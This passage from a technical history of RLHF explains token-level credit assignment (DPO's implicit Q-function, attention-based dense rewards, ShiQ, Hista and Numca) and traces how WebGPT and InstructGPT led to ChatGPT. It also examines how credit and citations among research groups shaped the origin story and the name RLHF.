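Rafailov and colleagues derived the same method in the token-level MDP. The log ratio for a text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so each token has its own score, β log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)). They proved that for the best policy, this score is the token's advantage in an MDP with a KL penalty. The model's logits then serve as the Q-function, which gives the value of each possible next token.

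If the model from the example with A and B is π₀ and β is 1, the best policy picks A with a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.5. It picks c after A with a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.8, and c after B with a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.2. For "B c", the score of B is log(0.36/0.5), or about −0.32, and that of c is log(0.40/0.2), or about 0.70. For "A c", the scores are 0.24 and 0.14. Both texts have the same total, 0.38, because they received the same reward. Yet B has a negative score and A a positive one, although the feedback concerned only whole texts.

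Comparisons of whole texts don't determine how the true reward is divided among the tokens, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that this doesn't matter for finding the best policy. If we take any function of the text so far that is zero for finished texts, and add to each token's reward the change that token makes in the function, the additions sum to the same number for every answer to a prompt. The comparisons and the best policy therefore stay the same.

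These statements apply to a perfectly trained model. To test what happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from an entry-level one to a "management position". Both errors stood out in the token scores, which hardly changed elsewhere. The example is promising, but they called for larger studies.

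They also tested whether searching for probable texts works like searching for texts with a high reward, as the theory predicts. When the search kept five candidate prefixes at each step instead of one, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five candidates, the summaries became much longer and worse, which the researchers interpreted as overoptimisation.

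### Rewards before the end

Another way to use the token-level view is to give the learner rewards at each token instead of only at the end. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives these rewards from the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's final calculation. The method divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If a text of three tokens scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens earn 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

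They compared this with a single reward at the end and with a reward split equally among all tokens, using PPO and the same total reward in every case. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
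| Answers in a dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The states, actions and transitions were identical in each row, so the differences come from how the reward was distributed. Attention shares clearly helped with film reviews and dialogue but made no clear difference to summaries. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, training with a single final reward often failed, but training with either kind of share remained stable. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the model trained with attention shares to the one trained with a final reward in 69% of cases.

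With PPO, splitting a reward equally among tokens still gives them different returns, because a token's return includes only the rewards from its own position onwards. If four tokens earn 0.25 each, their returns are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas GRPO would give all four the same factor.

Chan and colleagues argue that attention shares leave the best policy unchanged. The total reward for each text does stay the same, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because their proof treats the rest of the text as already determined by the prefix. When a model samples its tokens, the share for an early token depends on words the model hasn't written yet. A later word that improves the text then gets credit only for the shares that come after it.

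*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure differently, treating the model's raw scores as estimates of Q and training them to satisfy a Bellman equation with a KL penalty. The method works with stored texts from any source and needs neither pairs of answers nor a separate critic.

A standard Bellman update would be too slow, because it moves information back by one token at a time. With a reward only at the end, it could take 100 updates before the first of 100 tokens learned anything. ShiQ therefore links every prefix directly to everything that follows it. For a final reward R, it minimises the sum over all positions of

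(R − β log(π(rest) / π₀(rest)) − β(v(prefix) − v₀(prefix)))².

"Rest" means the remaining tokens, given the prefix. The function v is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the model's raw scores for the next token, and v₀ is the same quantity for the starting model. Their difference estimates the prefix's value. If all rewards are zero, the starting model already satisfies the equation, so training leaves it unchanged.

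In a small test, an agent moved across a grid of 25 squares. With a single reward of 7 in the far corner, ShiQ and two methods that judged whole trajectories all reached the goal. When the researchers moved 4 of the 7 points to a square on the way, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. With language models of 7 billion parameters and one reward per answer, ShiQ did about as well as the better of the whole-text methods. The token-level view therefore helped when there was information about individual steps, but added little when there was only a final score.

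### Can a critic tell good prefixes from bad ones?

The token-level view can reduce noise only if a system can estimate the value of a prefix. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods do this. They had the model complete about 5,000 unfinished solutions to about 1,000 math problems, 20 times each, and used the share of correct completions as the prefix's true value.

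GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate for every prefix of a problem. Its mean error was 0.164. PPO's critic, which is meant to distinguish between prefixes, had a mean error of 0.161 on new problems and 0.152 on problems it had trained on. Even a perfect estimate would show some error, because 20 completions only approximate the true value (when that value is 0.5, they miss by about 0.09 on average). Still, the critic's estimates were almost identical to the group average.

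This could explain why PPO and GRPO scored similarly in the experiments of Samineni and colleagues. PPO's critic could have assigned credit token by token, but it may have learned little more than how hard each problem was. If so, the scores were similar because the critic was weak, not because there were no useful differences between prefixes.

Chen and colleagues then developed two ways to estimate the value of a prefix without a critic. Numca uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. If ten of 40 solutions have produced the same intermediate results and eight of those ten reach the correct answer, a prefix with those results has a value of 0.8. Hista compares the network's internal representations of prefixes and averages the final rewards of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight.

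In a test on general math problems, Hista's error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for PPO's critic and 0.208 for the group average. Hista was roughly as accurate as completing each prefix two more times, which would take far more computation. Numca did best on problems with many intermediate numbers but was no better than the group average on science questions.

Better estimates of credit have so far led to only slightly better models for single answers to math problems. When the researchers added Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, the average score on eight math tests rose from 53.1 to 53.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 57.2 to 58.3 for one with 14 billion. In two other combinations of model and method, the score fell slightly.

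### Users who reply and tools that return results

The two views are equivalent only if the model knows what each action will lead to, which it doesn't when someone else adds to the text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train for tomorrow and is equally likely to want the morning or the evening. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for booking the right train and 0 for the wrong one. If it books at once, its average reward is 0.5. If it asks first, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it can always book the right train and get 0.9. No text written in advance can achieve this, because the right booking depends on the user's reply. One could still call the conversation a single choice, but the action would have to be a complete plan with a response to everything the user might say.

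Tools create the same situation, even when they are predictable. A calculator always returns the same result for the same sum, but the model writes the request before it has the result, and its next words should depend on that result.

The policy gradient still works in these settings, for the same reason it works for a robot with slipping wheels, and training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote. But a score for the whole conversation now depends on chance in the environment as well as in the model's own sampling.

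Credit for single tokens also becomes harder to calculate. Suppose a model sends a sensible query to a search tool that fails 20% of the time. The model's chance of solving the task is 0.9 if the search works and 0.1 if it fails, so the value after sending the query is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the search fails, the value drops to 0.1 even though the query was sensible. In a single answer, every change in value is due to a token the model chose, but here a fair method must separate the effects of the model's choices from those of the tool's failures.

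Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ in such a setting, using a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns and a program checks whether the outcome is correct. Two methods that learned from complete conversations improved the total reward, but ShiQ, which also used the timing of each reward, did better. This is an early result, since the experiment used one benchmark, one 7-billion-parameter model and only stored conversations. It agrees with the grid test, where the step-by-step method also had an advantage because of rewards along the way.

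According to Chen and colleagues, methods for assigning credit to tool-using agents still rely on hand-made rules. They propose Hista for these agents too, because extra samples take a lot of computation when interactions with tools are long. However, their training experiments covered only single answers.

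## How did this work reach ChatGPT, and who is credited?

In December 2021 OpenAI applied its summarisation method to a model that could search the web. Early in 2022 it used the method to train a model on requests of almost any kind, and in November it released ChatGPT.

### Answering questions with a browser

Open questions come without a source text for labellers to check, so *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had GPT-3 find its own sources. The questions came mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. At each step the model received a written summary of the question and the current web page, and replied with a command, such as to search, follow a link or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer supported by the quoted passages, so labellers could judge its claims without doing their own research.

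The researchers kept the 2020 method's comparisons, reward model, PPO and KL penalty. They added about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, because a pretrained model hasn't learned the browser's commands. They then trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons.

The best model used no reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the program returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred these answers 68% of the time to those of a model trained only on demonstrations. For a model trained with PPO, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggested that 64 attempts let the model visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. PPO also made the model's attempts less varied.

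Labellers preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which imitation alone would probably not have achieved. The experiment is good evidence for the reward model and weaker evidence for reinforcement learning. However, the better method has to generate 64 answers for every question, while PPO needs extra computation only during training.

### From one task to any request

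In the same month, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described an assistant for any task a person can put into text, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper on human preferences. They wanted the assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their first version was an ordinary language model with a prompt of 14 invented conversations. Users saw two replies to each request and picked one.

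Their experiments focused more on the preference model, their name for a reward model, than on reinforcement learning. They compared it with imitation learning, which trains a model only on good examples. When quality was a matter of degree, as with OpenAI's pairs of summaries, the preference model identified the better text more accurately, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with a program that passes or fails its tests. Training the preference model first on public data, such as votes on Reddit and on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, reduced the number of human judgements it needed.

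OpenAI then used the full method to train a general model called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model.

| | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts | Requests from users of OpenAI's models, and some by labellers |
| Texts for supervised training | Summaries by Reddit users | Answers by labellers, to about 13,000 prompts |
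| Judgement | The better of two texts | A ranking of four to nine texts |
| Data for the reward model | About 65,000 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | The same, usually mixed with further training on the original web text |

Summaries made up 4.2% of the requests. Nearly half asked the model to write something new, such as a story, and others asked it to answer questions, suggest ideas or rewrite a text. The labellers could no longer rely on a single definition of quality, so they had to work out what each user wanted.

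Ranking several answers at once gave more comparisons for the same amount of reading. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They then processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. With this change, the model processed each answer only once per update and predicted new judgements much better.

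Ouyang and colleagues called their reinforcement learning setup a "bandit environment" but applied the KL penalty at every token, so they too combined the whole-text and token-level views.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some older tests, including French–English translation. To limit this, the researchers added a term to the objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(web text).

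The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The second part rewards the model for still giving a high probability to the kind of text it was pretrained on, and γ sets the weight of this part. Adding the second part greatly reduced the drops in performance on the older tests and hardly changed how often labellers preferred the model's answers.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarisation, where every statement should come from the given text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

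Unlike in the summarisation experiments, the researchers also hired a second group of labellers who had supplied no training comparisons, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The model had evidently learned more than the habits of a few individuals. However, the second group came through the same hiring companies, so the test is weak evidence about users in general.

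### Still in dispute in October 2022

These results did not convince everyone outside OpenAI that reinforcement learning was worth the trouble. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, found "relatively little consensus" on whether to use it or collect more examples for supervised training. They traced its reputation for difficulty partly to criticism by Choshen and colleagues and partly to a lack of shared software and tests. OpenAI had not published its InstructGPT data, so nobody else could compare methods on it.

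They released a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning, in which each token is an action, and a benchmark of seven tasks called GRUE. The tasks included translation, news summaries, small talk and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Each task had one set of measures for success and another for how natural the writing was. For film reviews, a classifier measured how positive a text was, and GPT-2 measured how improbable its wording was. Without a KL penalty, the models easily got high rewards, but their writing became less natural.

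The researchers suspected that the huge number of possible tokens made training unstable. Their own method, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), is a version of PPO that blocks unlikely tokens:

1. A copy of the policy ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
2. The program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the policy picks from those that remain.
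4. After a fixed number of updates, the program replaces the copy with the current policy.

Suppose the model has written "The meeting is" and gives "cancelled", "on" and "off" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.85, the program blocks "off" because the first two tokens already add up to 0.9. The policy no longer wastes samples on improbable words, but here it also can't sample "off", which is correct, until the copy ranks it higher.

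According to Ramamurthy and colleagues, reinforcement learning generally matched human preferences better than supervised training did, and NLPO was more stable than PPO. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward gave better results than supervised training on five times as much data. A model with 220 million parameters, given supervised training and then NLPO, outperformed a supervised model with 3 billion.

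These findings favour reinforcement learning, but most of the rewards were automatic stand-ins for human preference, including ROUGE and BLEU. People judged some of the results, but the benchmark mainly tested how well a method could raise such scores while keeping the text natural. It did not establish whether new human judgements would be worth paying for on new tasks.

A month later OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection. The visible change was the dialogue format, which let users ask follow-up questions and let the model admit mistakes or reject a request.

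### Two research communities

OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" when it announced InstructGPT. Two groups of researchers had developed the technique for different reasons.

The groups in Heidelberg, Darmstadt and Maryland worked on language-processing tasks, such as translating talks or summarising news, and wanted cheaper training data or a better measure of quality. Nguyen and colleagues contrasted expensive reference translations with the "quick, dirty ratings" that users could supply. The Darmstadt researchers were concerned that scores from ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, often didn't match readers' judgments.

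Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They began with simulated robots and video games. Ziegler and colleagues turned to language because people often express complicated values in words. The team thought that learning rewards for language would be key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a false statement in a summary does little harm and is easy to spot. But they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and saw summarisation partly as practice for those systems.

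That difference probably helps explain why OpenAI moved on so quickly to requests of every kind. A language processing group could treat a better summariser as an achievement in itself, but a safety group needed a method that worked for any goal. OpenAI also had GPT-3, which could already attempt most of the tasks. But the two groups' motives overlapped. Stiennon and colleagues complained about ROUGE too, and argued that poor data and measures were holding summarisation back.

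### What the references show

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they followed the two earlier works they considered most similar to their own, Böhm and colleagues' summarisers from Darmstadt and OpenAI's 2019 experiments. They said their way of fitting a reward model came from research on ranking search results, where others had learned from users' ratings and clicks. For the KL penalty they cited Jaques and colleagues. They also listed earlier uses of human feedback in dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning questions into database queries) and other areas.

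OpenAI's article for general readers about the same project credited earlier work in a different order. It said the approach "follows directly" from OpenAI's previous work, and gave one sentence to other research on summaries and another to research on dialogue, parsing, translation and other tasks.

Nakano and colleagues built on the work of Stiennon and colleagues and cited none of the Heidelberg, Darmstadt or Maryland experiments. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues cited some of them. They wrote that researchers first developed RLHF for simple robots and Atari games and then applied it to summarisation, citing Böhm and colleagues among others for the summarisation work. They added that similar work in other areas had influenced this research, citing Kreutzer and colleagues for translation and Lawrence and Riezler for parsing.

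This list is generous, but it leaves out Nguyen and colleagues. Its three dialogue papers all date from 2019, although Walker had trained a telephone system on callers' predicted satisfaction by 2000. At least one entry is odd. Bahdanau and colleagues, who wrote the second translation paper, trained their system on automatic scores and used no human judgements.

A citation doesn't prove influence. Jaques and colleagues influenced a specific part of the method, since OpenAI's reward formula contains their penalty. Ouyang and colleagues' sentence about the translation and parsing experiments doesn't connect them with any particular part of the method.

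The continuity of staff is easier to trace. Paul Christiano worked on the robot and game experiments of 2017, the summarisers of 2019 and 2020, and InstructGPT. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, was one of InstructGPT's two team leads. John Schulman, who had led the development of PPO, worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT. By contrast, Kreutzer and colleagues in the Heidelberg group were continuing a line of work on translation and on learning from partial information. For methods, their 2018 paper cites Williams's REINFORCE, minimum risk training, Google's translation system and statistical learning from logged decisions.

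### Where does the name come from?

Kaufmann and colleagues write that researchers coined "RLHF" as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning". They cite three works from 2021 and 2022: the papers on Anthropic's assistant and InstructGPT, and the ChatGPT announcement. Askell and colleagues did use the abbreviation in December 2021, applying it to the 2017 experiments with robots and games. The researchers who ran those experiments had used the older term.

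Nguyen and colleagues had already used the phrase in July 2017, when they opened their abstract by calling machine translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". The date that Kaufmann and colleagues give can therefore apply only to the abbreviation and its spread.

The meaning of the phrase had also shifted. Nguyen and colleagues used it for the problem of improving a system through users' ratings of single translations. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it for the procedure of fitting a reward model to comparisons and then applying PPO. Readers will miss the translation work if they search only for the later procedure, and will miss the 2019 paper if they search for the phrase, because its title used "human preferences" instead.

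People still used the term RLHF loosely after ChatGPT. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as an extension of reinforcement learning in which a human teacher gives feedback in addition to the usual reward. In the procedure behind ChatGPT, by contrast, people's judgements alone define the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only methods of this second kind.

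### How later accounts tell the origin

ChatGPT also changed where accounts of the method begin. The survey *RLHF* (2025) reasonably dates the method's popularity to ChatGPT's release. It takes the whole-text view of writing. Psychologists had held since the 1920s that people are better at comparing than at scoring, and both groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 built their methods on comparisons. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on learning from unverified rewards, nevertheless credits Christiano and colleagues with this insight and names them as the pioneers.

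The fullest recent history is a chapter in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Nathan Lambert, who also co-wrote the 2023 history of reward and preference, begins with TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person scores an agent's actions as it works. He then covers the 2017 work on robots and games, OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, the summarisers, WebGPT, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. He mentions neither the translation experiments nor Böhm and colleagues. He says he chose recent work that led to ChatGPT, and refers readers to surveys for the rest.

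Kaufmann and colleagues go back further, to programs that learned from people's rewards in 2001, and credit the two groups of 2011. Lambert describes TAMER as learning a reward model, but Kaufmann and colleagues say it treated a person's score as an estimate of Q, an action's long-term value, and not as a reward. On that reading, TAMER is less like today's method, because the person has already judged the consequences and the program doesn't need to work them out. Their section on origins also has a gap, since it doesn't mention language until it reaches the name RLHF in 2021.

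*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests why the language version came to dominate these accounts. Fixed measures work badly for language, so a reward learned from people was more useful there than in a game with a score. The textbook also calls the environment of RLHF "partly social", because the reward comes from human judgement, with its biases.

The short history is largely right about how OpenAI arrived at ChatGPT. The same people applied the reward model and the comparisons first to robots, then to summaries and then to instructions, and they explained in each paper what they had taken from the one before. The short history is less reliable about who first trained text systems on human judgements. Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty for melodies in 2016, and in 2018 Kreutzer and colleagues fitted a reward model to students' ratings and trained a translation system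 with it. Both came before the 2019 paper that, Lambert writes, formalised many of the field's standard terms, including reward models and KL distances.
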